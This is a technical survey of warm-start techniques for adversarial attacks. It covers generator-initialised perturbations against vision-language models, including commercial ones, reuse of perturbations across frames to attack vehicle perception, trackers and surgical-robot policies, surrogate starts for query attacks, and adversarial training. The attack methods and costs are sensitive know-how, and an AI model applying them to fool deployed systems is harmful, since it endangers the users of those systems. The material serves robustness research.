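| MPCAttack from SPARK | 59.9 | 57.8 | 40.9 |
| M-Attack-V2 from noise | 50.5 | 49.7 | 30.7 |
| M-Attack-V2 from SPARK | 65.8 | 64.5 | 45.4 |

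On familiar classes, starting from SPARK raised the success rates of PRAFAttack, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 points. Generating the starting point took 0.37 trillion arithmetic operations, about as many as two of PRAFAttack's 300 steps.

The larger gains for MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 may come more from a better loss than from a head start. SPARK was trained with PRAFAttack's loss, which produces the strongest of the three attacks, and its output alone, before any attack steps, already beat both of the other attacks on familiar classes. Starting from SPARK therefore gives them some of the benefit of PRAFAttack's loss. The group also trained a version of SPARK with MPCAttack's loss, which reached 41.6% on its own, but did not report using it as a start for MPCAttack. That test would have separated the two effects. PRAFAttack's gain of 7.4 points is the cleanest measure of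 a warm start, because the generator and the attack share a loss.

### Fewer steps or a better final result

PRAFAttack is the attack that did slightly better in 50 steps from the generator's output than in 300 from noise. These are its success rates on familiar classes, in per cent, with a dash where the group shows the result only as a point on a curve:

| PRAFAttack steps | 0 | 50 | 300 | 600 |
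|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SPARK | 53.4 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| From noise | – | – | 61.6 | 66.8 |

Between 300 and 600 steps, the attack from noise gained 5.2 points and the attack from SPARK gained 1.2, so SPARK's lead shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4. Across all three test sets combined, the average lead shrank from 8.1 points to 3.1. At 600 steps, it was still statistically significant for four of the six models after correction for multiple tests.

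The number of steps saved did not shrink, however. It was at least 250 at a success rate of 61.6% and about 400 at 66.8%. The second figure relies on linear interpolation, which suggests that the attack from SPARK reached 66.8% after about 200 steps. It probably reached that rate sooner, because success rates usually rise fastest at the beginning.

Shahgir and colleagues conclude that SPARK does more than speed up the early part of the attack, because some of the benefit remains after 600 steps. That is possible, but the attack started from noise was still improving at that point. A run of 1,200 or 2,400 steps would show whether it catches up.

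A fixed start can also save many steps if it has the right training. The attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* computes a universal perturbation for each target from one learned start. To train that start, the researchers refined it separately for several targets, moved it part of the way towards the average of the results, and repeated the process. They then adapted it to each target with 20 images. The table gives success rates on GPT-4o for images that played no part in the optimisation:

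| Passes over the 20 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the learned start (%) | 54.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| From zero (%) | 25.0 | 42.3 | 48.0 | 52.0 |

Here too, 50 passes from the learned start beat 300 from a cold start, and the lead shrank as the attack ran longer. The success rates aren't comparable with SPARK's, because this attack had to work on unseen images and its threshold for success was a similarity of 0.3 instead of 0.5. But the result suggests comparing SPARK with a control that starts PRAFAttack from one stored perturbation per target. If the control worked about as well, much of SPARK's benefit would come from knowing the target, and its generator would hardly need the source image.

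### Why the generated start saves so many steps

A saving of 250 steps is far more than the linear model allows. With ε = 16/255 and steps of 1/255, an attack from zero reaches the best corner in 16 steps, so even a perfect start can save at most 16 steps, or 32 compared with a start from noise. PRAFAttack takes hundreds of steps because the gradient keeps changing.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes between steps in M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2. M-Attack takes new random crops of the source and target images at every step, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients was close to zero, even where the crops overlapped. The encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift in the crop changes the contents of every patch, which changes the gradient.

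This would make progress very slow. If successive gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.01 and share only one useful direction, each gradient has a similarity of only 0.1 with that direction. The attack then needs roughly ten times as many steps, or about 160 to get from zero to the edge of the budget. PRAFAttack also uses M-Attack's random crops. SPARK's training included more than eight million randomly cropped samples, which would average out much of this noise, so its output could contain the useful direction from the start.

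The results for M-Attack-V2 don't fit this explanation very well. Its averaging over several crops raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2, which would cut the 160 steps in the example to about 36. It should therefore need a warm start less, yet it gained more from SPARK than the other two attacks. The benefit of PRAFAttack's loss may have outweighed the difference in noise.

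Another possibility is that SPARK leads to perturbations that transfer better to the victim models without being any better on the surrogate encoders. The larger generator had a lower loss but also a lower success rate, so a lower loss does not always mean better transfer. One could test this by comparing the surrogate loss after 300 steps from each start. If the losses were equal and the success rates still differed, the advantage would come from better transfer. Shahgir and colleagues report only success rates and similarity scores for the refined attacks.

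PRAFAttack's schedule might reduce the benefit of the warm start. The attack aims first at a version of the target reduced to 56 by 56 pixels, then at a 112-pixel version, and finally at the full 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues designed this to keep the early steps stable, when the perturbation contains no useful information yet. SPARK's output was trained against the full-resolution target, so the first stage may undo some of its detail. This would be easy to test by skipping that stage.

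### Unseen classes, other encoders and another judge

In SPARK's training data, each source class always had the same target class, so the generator could have learned a pattern for each of the 800 pairs, much like the stored patterns in ROOM. Its results without refinement suggest that it did so to some extent. Its success rate was 12.6 points lower on unseen classes than on seen ones, while the success rate of PRAFAttack started from noise was only 2.8 points lower.

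On unfamiliar data, SPARK's perturbations kept their value as warm starts much better than their strength as standalone attacks. Starting from them, PRAFAttack gained 7.8 points on unseen classes and 9.0 on ObjectNet, slightly more than the 7.4 on familiar classes. The perturbations alone succeeded on only a fifth of the ObjectNet images, so a perturbation can be a useful starting point even if it usually fails as an attack.

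The group also tested SPARK with a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five surrogate encoders. Only two of them were among the three in SPARK's training. Without retraining, SPARK raised the average success rate on the six open models from 72.6% to 76.2% on familiar classes. On three commercial models, the results were:

| Victim model | From noise (%) | From SPARK (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9 | 36.8 |
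| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 | 50.7 |

The average gain on these three models was 4.4 points. It was 6.0 points on unseen classes and 4.1 on ObjectNet. The gains on the open models were smaller than those with three encoders, either because the starting point fits the new encoders less well or because a stronger attack leaves less room for improvement.

Adding encoders helped more than adding SPARK, but took much more computation. Going from three encoders to five raised the success rate when starting from noise by 11 points and took about 16 times as much computation. Using SPARK with three encoders raised the success rate by 7.4 points and took less than 1% more computation, not counting SPARK's training.

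All these success rates depend on the judge. A second language model, GPT-6.1 Terra, scored the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions from the five-encoder attacks. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.94, but the second judge's were 0.116 higher on average. Switching to the second judge raised the success rate of attacks started from noise on familiar classes from 72.6% to 82.4%, a much bigger change than SPARK made.

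With the more lenient judge, SPARK's gain in success rate fell from 3.7 points to 2.9 on familiar classes, from 4.8 to 3.8 on unseen classes and from 5.9 to 4.4 on ObjectNet. The gain in average similarity score was about 0.03 with both judges. The more lenient judge already counted many borderline cases as successes, so there were fewer failures that a better start could turn into successes. The average score is therefore safer for comparing starts across papers than the success rate, which shifts with the threshold.

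### Using a different perturbation budget

SPARK's tanh output has the budget built in, so an attacker who wants a smaller perturbation has to shrink the output or retrain the generator. Shahgir and colleagues tried both for a budget of 8/255, half the original. These are the success rates of the generated perturbations on familiar classes, without any PGD steps:

| Perturbation | Success at 8/255 (%) |
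|---|---|
| Trained at 16/255, final output halved | 2.6 |
| Trained at 16/255, final output clipped | 3.8 |
| Trained at 16/255, clipped before the first pass and after every pass | 5.3 |
| Trained at 8/255 | 22.1 |

The smaller budget makes every attack harder, and PRAFAttack itself reached only 22.5% after 300 steps from noise. The budget doesn't explain the gap between 5.3% and 22.1%, though, because it was the same for both perturbations. The retrained generator must have produced patterns that work better at low strength.

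This experiment tested the halved and clipped perturbations as complete attacks, without refining them with PGD, so the results don't show that they would make poor starts. Halving or clipping a perturbation doesn't change its signs, and in the linear model the value of a start's direction depends only on its signs. The ObjectNet results also show that a weak attack can be a useful start. An attacker who already has a generator for 16/255 should probably try its halved output as a start before training a new one.

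Starting from the retrained generator's output did raise PRAFAttack's success rate at 8/255, from 22.5% to 25.4% after 300 steps and from 25.0% to 26.8% after 600. The warm start again saved about half the steps, since 300 steps from SPARK did slightly better than 600 from noise.

### When the training pays for itself

With a generator, the break-even number also has to include g, the computation for generating each start:

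N = C / (a − b − g).

As before, C is the offline computation, here used for training, while a and b are the computation for one attack from the cold start and the prepared start, respectively. The comparison makes sense only if the two attacks are about equally successful.

Training SPARK took 13.1 EFLOPs (13.1 million trillion arithmetic operations), mostly because of the number of samples. Training ran for 256,000 iterations on batches of 32, which used each image pair about 160 times. Each sample needs four passes through the generator and four through the encoders, forward and backward.

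With five encoders, 100 steps from SPARK did about as well as 300 from noise. A 300-step attack takes 893.3 TFLOPs (trillion operations), a 100-step attack takes 297.8, and generating the start takes 0.37. The saving is about 595 TFLOPs per image, so Shahgir and colleagues put the break-even number at about 22,000 images. The other two rows in this table apply the same formula to their results with three encoders:

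| Attack | Steps from noise | Steps from SPARK | Saved per image (TFLOPs) | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five encoders, 16/255 | 300 | 100 | 595 | 22,000 |
| Three encoders, 16/255 | 300 | 50 | 47 | 278,000 |
| Three encoders, 8/255 | 600 | 300 | 57 | 231,000 |

With three encoders, SPARK removes five sixths of the steps instead of two thirds, but it has to be used on more than twelve times as many images before it saves more compute than its training used. This is because each step takes much less compute, so removing steps saves less. The generator is therefore most worth training for someone who already plans to run an attack that needs a lot of compute.

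The break-even number also depends on the attacker's target success rate. PRAFAttack reaches 66.8% after 600 steps from noise with three encoders. To match that, an attack from SPARK needs about 200 steps by the earlier interpolation, which lowers the break-even number to roughly 174,000. An attacker who runs all 300 steps never saves as much computation as the training used, but gets a higher success rate.

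In practice, running time may matter more than the number of operations. Wang and colleagues report that PRAFAttack with five encoders takes 109 seconds per image on an A100, a common data-centre processor. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, stopping after 100 steps saves about 73 seconds per image, or around 450 processor-hours over 22,000 images. Training and attacking may use the hardware with different efficiency, so the break-even number could be higher or lower when calculated from hours instead of operations.

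These figures include only the final training run, not any earlier experiments to find a good design. But one generator can serve several attacks and sets of encoders, as the tests with MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 and the five-encoder attack show. Shahgir and colleagues have also published SPARK's weights, so anyone who can use them unchanged can skip training and save computation from the first image.

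## Carrying a perturbation over from an earlier frame or another model

Successive video frames look much alike, and networks trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. An attacker can therefore start from the perturbation just computed for the previous frame or for a similar model, without training a generator. This starting point is always slightly out of date because the scene has changed or the weights differ, as they also do between epochs of adversarial training.

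### One gradient step per scan

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks on self-driving vehicles that share what they see. Each vehicle runs the first layers of a detection network on its own lidar scan and sends the resulting feature map to the others. The receiving vehicle combines the maps and predicts a box around every object. One malicious vehicle adds a perturbation of at most 0.1 per entry to the map it sends. Scans arrive ten times a second, so the attacker takes only one gradient step per scan, starting from the previous scan's perturbation.

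By then the malicious vehicle has moved, and a parked car appears elsewhere in its feature map. The attack compensates by moving the perturbation before updating it:

δ(t+1) = H(δ(t)) − α·∇L(H(δ(t)))

H is a rigid transformation (a shift and a rotation) that maps the vehicle's old position and heading to the new ones. The update subtracts the α term because this loss is low when the detections are wrong. As in ordinary PGD, the attack then clips the result to the budget.

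The table gives average precision, which measures detection quality, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The number of vehicles includes the malicious one.

| | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
| New one-step attack on each scan | 56.98 | 80.21 | 87.05 |
| Previous perturbation, not realigned | 7.17 | 52.35 | 77.37 |
| Previous perturbation, realigned | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |

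Reusing the perturbation from earlier scans lowered average precision about three to four times as much as attacking each scan separately. Reuse adds more steps, so after one second the perturbation has received ten gradient updates, each on a slightly different scan. The reused perturbation's starting size can't explain the difference, because the separate attacks used full-size FGSM steps.

Realignment made little difference. Tu and colleagues call its benefit modest, but it made the attack slightly weaker with two vehicles and helped by as much as one point only with six. This may be because the attack does not depend on where the errors appear, so a false object still counts if it ends up a metre from its previous position. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, a 2023 paper on faking and hiding objects, reproduced the attack and found that it added an average of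 56 false objects to each scan.

The attack also depended on the network being undefended. With four vehicles, adversarial training against one attacker raised average precision under attack from 52.31 to 90.00, almost the same as without an attack.

### Adding or hiding one object

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* reuses perturbations for the harder task of making one imaginary vehicle appear in a chosen place or one real vehicle disappear. The attack confines the perturbation to a 5-by-5-metre square around the target. When the target moves from cell (x₀, y₀) of the feature map to (x₁, y₁), the attack shifts the whole perturbation by the same offset.

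One gradient step took 67 of the 100 milliseconds between scans, and the whole procedure took 89. The vehicle can't wait that long before sending its map, so the attack computes the perturbation on one scan, moves it to where the target should be next, and applies it to the following scan. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* includes a similar lag in its threat model. It suggests that an attacker who is too slow to compute a perturbation at every time point should compute perturbations for several future points at once.

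The attack on vehicles also uses an offline start. The attacker prepares a dense cluster of lidar points, shaped like the vehicle to be added or like an object that hides the real one, and inserts it into the scan before computing the feature map. This takes less than a millisecond. With one gradient step per scan, the success rates over 300 scenarios for each task were:

| Start | Adding a vehicle (%) | Hiding a vehicle (%) |
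|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.3 | 56.0 |
| Previous perturbation | 56.7 | 54.0 |
| Prepared points | 68.0 | 57.7 |
| Both | 90.0 | 93.0 |

Each start helps when the attack adds a vehicle, and using both helps most. When the attack hides a vehicle, neither start alone makes a difference larger than chance would explain, but the two together gain 37 points. The paper does not explain this, and its main results give 99.3% instead of 93.0% for what appears to be the same attack.

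The combination also beat an attack that wasn't limited to one step per scan and succeeded in 60.3% and 78.7% of scenarios. That attack had no prepared starting points and used a penalty instead of the 5-metre mask, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting points, but it suggests that they did more than save time. The experiments always moved the perturbation with its target. Omitting that shift would probably hurt this attack more than the one by Tu and colleagues, because an imaginary vehicle has to appear in one particular place.

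### Steering a visual tracker

A visual tracker receives a box around an object in the first frame of a video and must find the object in every later frame. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019), unrelated to the generator of the same name, attacks such trackers. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a path for the predicted box, and the attack succeeds on a frame if the centre of the box is within 20 pixels of that path.

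The group first tried copying perturbations without updating them. On a tracker built on the AlexNet network, ten steps of the Basic Iterative Method on every frame succeeded on 69.6% of frames. Attacking every tenth frame and copying the perturbation to the nine in between succeeded on 53.7%. Attacking a random tenth of the frames and copying in the same way succeeded on 17.8%. The group infers from the last two figures that a perturbation keeps some of its effect for about ten frames.

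That comparison is doubtful because both copying schemes should average about one step per frame, but the reported averages were 4.6 for the regular scheme and 0.95 for the random one.

The paper's own method starts each frame from the previous perturbation and takes two more steps. Every 30 frames it discards the perturbation and starts again with ten steps, so it averages about 2.3 steps per frame. An extra term in the loss keeps the changes between frames sparse. The table compares this method with attacking each frame separately on the same schedule of two and ten steps, again on the AlexNet tracker. The untargeted columns give the drop in the share of frames where the tracker finds the object.

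| Dataset | Targeted success, separate (%) | Targeted success, reused (%) | Untargeted drop, separate (points) | Untargeted drop, reused (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 38.8 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| VOT2018 | 48.5 | 78.9 | 57.4 | 61.6 |
| UAV123 | 28.7 | 54.8 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| LaSOT | 17.4 | 48.9 | 32.0 | 38.2 |

Reusing perturbations adds only four to seven points when the attack aims to make the tracker lose the object, because two steps from scratch are often enough for that. It adds 26 to 36 points when the attack aims to steer the box along a path, which two steps from scratch rarely achieve. In this targeted attack on OTB100, the reused perturbations were also smaller on average (1.36 against 2.14), so again the gain does not come from larger perturbations. The gain was smaller on a tracker with the deeper ResNet-50 network, where reuse raised targeted success on OTB100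 only from 17.1% to 23.8%.

Another table in the paper gives 78.9% for the targeted attack on OTB100, with an average perturbation of 1.04. Both numbers match the untargeted results exactly, which suggests a copying error, so 74.6% is the safer figure. Even with reuse, the attack took 62 milliseconds per frame, or about 16 frames per second, which is roughly half the speed of ordinary video.

### A fixed perturbation or a new one every time

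The opposite of updating at every frame is to apply one universal perturbation throughout. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* compared this with a new PGD run for each camera image. The researchers attacked three kinds of control network while a surgical robot moved a piece of foam (debridement) or pushed a needle through artificial tissue (suturing). The table gives the share of ten trials in which the robot completed its task:

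| Task and control network | No attack | Fixed perturbation | New PGD run | PGD time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 84 |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4,642 |
| Debridement, π₀ | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 3,050 |
| Suturing, ACT | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 103 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 4,841 |
| Suturing, π₀ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 3,201 |

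Applying the fixed perturbation took 0.1 milliseconds. PGD stopped every trial but visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students noticed the PGD attack after 1.8 seconds on average and the fixed perturbation after 6.3 seconds.

The camera and much of the scene stayed still, which should make it easier to reuse a perturbation from an earlier frame. Going from ten steps per frame to the 2.25 that Guo and colleagues report reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 4.4. The same reduction in running time would bring PGD on ACT down to around 20 milliseconds per image, but an attack on Diffusion Policy would still take about a second.

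*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines offline preparation with reuse between frames. It attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and keeps a running internal state. Offline, it runs PGD on 600 frames and extracts the 32 directions that account for most of the resulting perturbations. Online, it adjusts only the coefficients of these directions. It starts from the previous frame's coefficients, takes eight steps, and then averages the old and new values with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

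On a simulated walking task, CIVA lowered the agent's reward by 26.1%, while a fixed universal perturbation lowered it by 23.3% and ordinary PGD on all the pixels by 12.6%. On the video game Pong, CIVA lowered the score by 85.7% and the fixed perturbation by 14.3%. The experiments don't isolate the warm start, so they can't show how much it contributed to these reductions.

Surprisingly, a fixed perturbation beat PGD on the walking task. The group suggests that the agent's internal state smooths out perturbations that change from frame to frame. If so, reuse would strengthen the attack as well as save steps, because it makes successive perturbations more alike. But when the group removed the averaging, the perturbation changed almost three times as much between frames and the attack became slightly stronger (26.8%).

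### What makes an old perturbation useless

Motion matters most for perturbations with fine detail. If neighbouring coordinates have unrelated signs, moving the image by a single pixel reduces the sign agreement to one half, while a coarse pattern stays largely aligned after a shift of several pixels. Realignment helps only with the motion it models. The transformation used by Tu and colleagues corrects for the malicious vehicle's movement, but not for the movement of an oncoming car. With a tracker, some realignment happens automatically, because the attack perturbs only the region that the tracker cuts out around its last predicted position.

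A cut to another scene is worse, because the new frame has nothing to align the old perturbation with. In the linear model with ε/α = 4, a full-size start with p = 0.5 finishes four steps later than a start from zero. At two steps per frame, this delays the attack by two frames. Averaging prolongs the problem, because with CIVA's weights the old coefficients still carry 24% of the weight after five frames.

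Discarding the perturbation every 30 frames limits the damage but also throws away good starting points. An attacker could instead compute the loss at the old perturbation and at zero, which takes two forward passes, and begin from whichever is better.

An old perturbation can be a bad starting point if the attacker's goal changes, even if the image stays the same. In the tracker experiments, the target paths moved by small random offsets from frame to frame, and two steps were evidently enough to follow them. If the attacker instead wanted the box on the other side of the picture, the old perturbation would pull it the wrong way and could be a worse start than noise. In a related case with the surgical robots, fixed perturbations computed from debridement images worked poorly on suturing.

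### Starting from an attack on a surrogate

The second kind of outdated start is a perturbation computed on another model. Such perturbations often fail when used as attacks without further optimization. Those that Guo and colleagues computed on the AlexNet tracker lowered the precision of the ResNet-50 tracker by 2.0 points, while those computed on the ResNet-50 tracker itself lowered it by 29.8 points. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) asked whether starting from failed examples could still reduce the work an attack needs.

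Their attacker can send images to the target model and see its scores but can't compute gradients. Each query takes time, may cost money and increases the risk of detection. One of the two attacks they used, NES, estimates the gradient from the scores:

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) · Σ f(x + σuᵢ)·uᵢ, over i = 1 to N

Here x is the current image, f is the score the attacker wants to change, σ is a small number and each uᵢ is a random direction. A direction that raises the score gets more weight in the sum than one that lowers it, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the score. PGD then uses ĝ in place of the exact gradient. The other attack, AutoZOOM, also estimates gradients from random directions, but first subtracts the score of the current image.

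Each step now takes N queries instead of one backward pass, and the estimated gradient ĝ is poorly aligned with the true gradient. If the score is locally linear and the image has D coordinates, the cosine similarity between the two is about √(N/(N + D)). For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates and N = 100, the similarity is about 0.026. Such an attack needs many steps, so a good starting perturbation can save many more of them than in white-box PGD.

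The hybrid attack first runs 100 steps of PGD on several local surrogates at once and sends the resulting image to the target. If it works, the attack has used one query. If not, the query-based attack continues from that image and stays within ε of the original. The reported totals include only queries, not local steps, because queries are the scarce resource.

### How many queries the surrogate saves

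The next table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example, including queries spent on images where the attack failed. The last column excludes images on which the surrogate's example worked immediately, so it isolates the benefit of the warm start. The percentages saved are calculated from the paper's query counts. Attacks on ordinary networks were targeted, and attacks on adversarially trained ones were untargeted.

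| Target model | Immediate success (%) | Attack | Queries from original image | Queries from surrogate example | Saved, all images (%) | Saved, remaining images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 62.8 | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 | 82 | 76 |
| | | NES | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 63.6 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 | 77 | 64 |
| | | NES | 1,091 | 340 | 69 | 43 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.4 | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32 | 31 |
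| | | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23 | 21 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.1 | AutoZOOM | 50,102 | 49,776 | 1 | −1 |
| | | NES | 83,881 | 69,275 | 17 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1 | AutoZOOM | 2,632 | 2,532 | 4 | 4 |
| | | NES | 7,371 | 7,317 | 1 | 0 |

On ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, starting from the surrogate example saved 43% to 76% of the queries even on images where that example did not fool the target network at first. The overall saving on ImageNet was 32% with AutoZOOM and 23% with NES, although according to the paper's text it was at least one third for every ordinary network.

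The ImageNet result is still notable, because the surrogate's examples almost never worked by themselves. SPARK's generated starts behaved similarly on unfamiliar photographs.

Starting from the surrogate example saved practically no queries on the adversarially trained networks. The apparent exception, a 17% saving for NES on MNIST, comes from a handful of images, since the success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.5%. Failed attacks also dominate these averages. On CIFAR-10 with AutoZOOM, 35.7% of attacks from the original image ran to the limit of 4,000 queries, which accounts for 84% of all queries. Excluding those queries, the successful attacks still got hardly any faster, taking about 410 queries from the original image and 404 from the surrogate example.

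Starting from a precomputed perturbation sometimes made the attack worse. AutoZOOM did better starting from the original image for 269 of 1,000 images on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but for at most 28 on the ordinary MNIST network.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

Adversarial training makes a network rely on different features of an image, so Suya and colleagues suspected that their ordinary surrogates were simply the wrong kind. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two adversarially trained surrogates:

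| Target | Surrogates | Immediate success (%) | Queries saved, AutoZOOM (%) | Queries saved, NES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 63.6 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 18.4 | 35.7 | 31.2 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 10.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 40.7 | 20.5 | 32.1 |

For each target, surrogates whose examples transferred better also saved more queries. The relation is weaker across targets. On the ordinary network, an immediate success rate of 18.4% came with query savings of about a third, while on the adversarially trained network, a rate of 40.7% came with smaller savings. One likely reason is that transferred examples tend to belong to easy images, which would have needed few queries anyway.

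Attacking all five surrogates together did not produce starts that worked well on both kinds of target. These starts transferred to the ordinary network 63.5% of the time and to the adversarially trained one 9.5% of the time, about as well as starts from the ordinary surrogates alone. The group suspects that the local attack concentrated on the networks that were easier to fool.

In another experiment, the group retrained the surrogates during the attack on images from earlier query-based attacks, labelled by the target. On the ordinary MNIST network, this raised immediate success from 60.6% to 74.7% and cut AutoZOOM's queries from 282 to 194. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, immediate success fell from 65.6% to 19.7% and queries rose from 276 to 459. That was still far fewer than the 1,203 queries the attack needed from the original image, so a start can save many queries even after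 losing most of its immediate successes.

Surrogates help even though the group found their gradients almost orthogonal to the target's, because in so many dimensions even a small cosine similarity is useful. On a photograph of the size above, a similarity of only 0.05 would be as good as an estimate from about 380 queries. A surrogate example also results from 100 steps on several networks, which should average out some of what is peculiar to each gradient.

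Perturbations inside a network transfer less easily, because two networks can represent the same information in different ways. For example, if two networks have the same channels in a different order, a perturbation made for one will change the wrong channels in the other. When Tu and colleagues attacked shared feature maps through an ordinary surrogate, average precision with two vehicles fell only from 82.19 to 81.31. When they trained the surrogate to produce feature maps that another network could not distinguish from the target's, it fell to 72.45. Realigning the models in this way might also make a perturbation carried over from one to the other a better starting point.

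An attacker with query access can estimate how good a start is from the query that tests the surrogate example. That query also returns the target's scores, and a lower attack loss on the target usually means that fewer further queries are needed. Suya and colleagues used this loss to decide which images to attack first. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ordinary surrogates, finding ten more adversarial examples took 1,248 queries when they attacked the images with the lowest loss first and 26,336 when they attacked in random order.

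## Reusing perturbations during adversarial training

Adversarial training updates the network after every batch of images, so perturbations computed against earlier versions go out of date. But they stay useful for a while, and training can reuse them many times because it attacks the same images repeatedly.

The standard method of Mądry and colleagues runs a full PGD attack on each image every time it appears in training. Updating the weights takes about as much computation as one attack step, so training with K-step attacks takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 110 epochs (passes through the training set) with ten-step attacks requires 55 million attack steps. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that training one CIFAR-10 network took 2,027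 minutes, of which the attacks took 1,813.

A stored perturbation could replace most of these gradient steps. It needs almost no offline computation because training already runs the attacks that produce it. Someone attacking a fixed network wants the attack to succeed quickly, whereas developers want a network that resists strong attacks after less training. For developers, higher accuracy under attack is therefore the better result.

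### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced Free adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. It relies on the backward pass that every network needs to update its weights. With little extra work, the same pass also gives the gradient with respect to the image. For each batch, the method repeats three operations m times:

1. Compute both gradients at x + δ.
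2. Update the weights.
3. Move δ by ε in the direction of the image gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.

The perturbation carries over between these repeats, or replays, so each one takes the attack a step further. To keep the total computation the same, the method divides the number of epochs by m, so a run of 200 epochs becomes 25 epochs with eight replays of each batch.

The perturbation also stays in place when the batch changes, so each new image starts with the perturbation of whichever image held its position in the previous batch. The first replay trains on this borrowed perturbation, because the weight update uses δ before it moves. With m = 2, the network sees each image once with a borrowed perturbation and once after a single step from it. That may be why two replays gave much less robustness than eight on CIFAR-10:

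| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

Free training with eight replays matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time, and it needs to store only one batch of perturbations. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly better than PGD training (25.9% versus 22.8%). On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, it reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which took three and a half times as long.

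Sharing one backward pass can also make training unstable. This happened in *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a method that trains on clean and adversarial images together, when the gradients were simply recycled. The suspected cause was a mismatch in how the network normalised its activations during the attack and the weight update.

### Zero, noise or the previous batch

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, saw little reason for one batch's perturbation to be a good start for the next. They suspected that Free training worked simply because its attack did not start from zero. To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks against single-step FGSM attacks with different starts and evaluated them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the root-mean-square size of a coordinate of the training perturbation, assuming that the start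 is unrelated to the gradient.

| Start | Step size | Accuracy under attack (%) | Typical coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.0 | 8.0/255 |
| Previous batch | 8/255 | 42.4 | 6.5/255 |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 44.0 | 6.5/255 |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 46.1 | 7.1/255 |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 0.0 | 8.0/255 |

Starting from noise did slightly better than starting from the previous batch's perturbation, so the reused perturbation gave little useful direction. This fits the earlier estimate that even a perturbation optimised to be universal has a sign agreement of only about 0.52 on a PGD-trained network.

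Each of these runs took about 12 minutes. With the same techniques for speeding up training, a single step from noise reached 45% in 6 minutes, while Free training and seven-step PGD training each needed about 17 minutes. But when PGD training ran for 69 minutes, it reached 50.7%, well above any of the single-step results.

Wong and colleagues attribute the two failures to the values that the perturbations take. A full step from zero puts every coordinate with a nonzero gradient at −ε or +ε, and they argue that the network then becomes robust only at those values. The network trained with the previous-batch start stayed robust, which is a problem for this explanation if its first batch started from zero, as in Free training. Steps of size ε could then produce only the values −ε, 0 and +ε, except in pixels at the edge of the valid range.

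The typical size of the perturbations separates the failures from the successes better. Both failed runs trained on perturbations with nearly every coordinate at the edge of the budget, while the other three used smaller ones. This supports the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that noise helps by making the final perturbation smaller. But five runs are not much evidence, and size can't fully explain the failures, because the random start also fails if training goes on for long enough.

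### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within one or a few epochs, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, while the network gets better at resisting the single-step attack it trains on. Clean accuracy may even rise. They recommend running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopping training as soon as accuracy under that attack drops. With early stopping, their zero-start network had 38.9% accuracy under attack.

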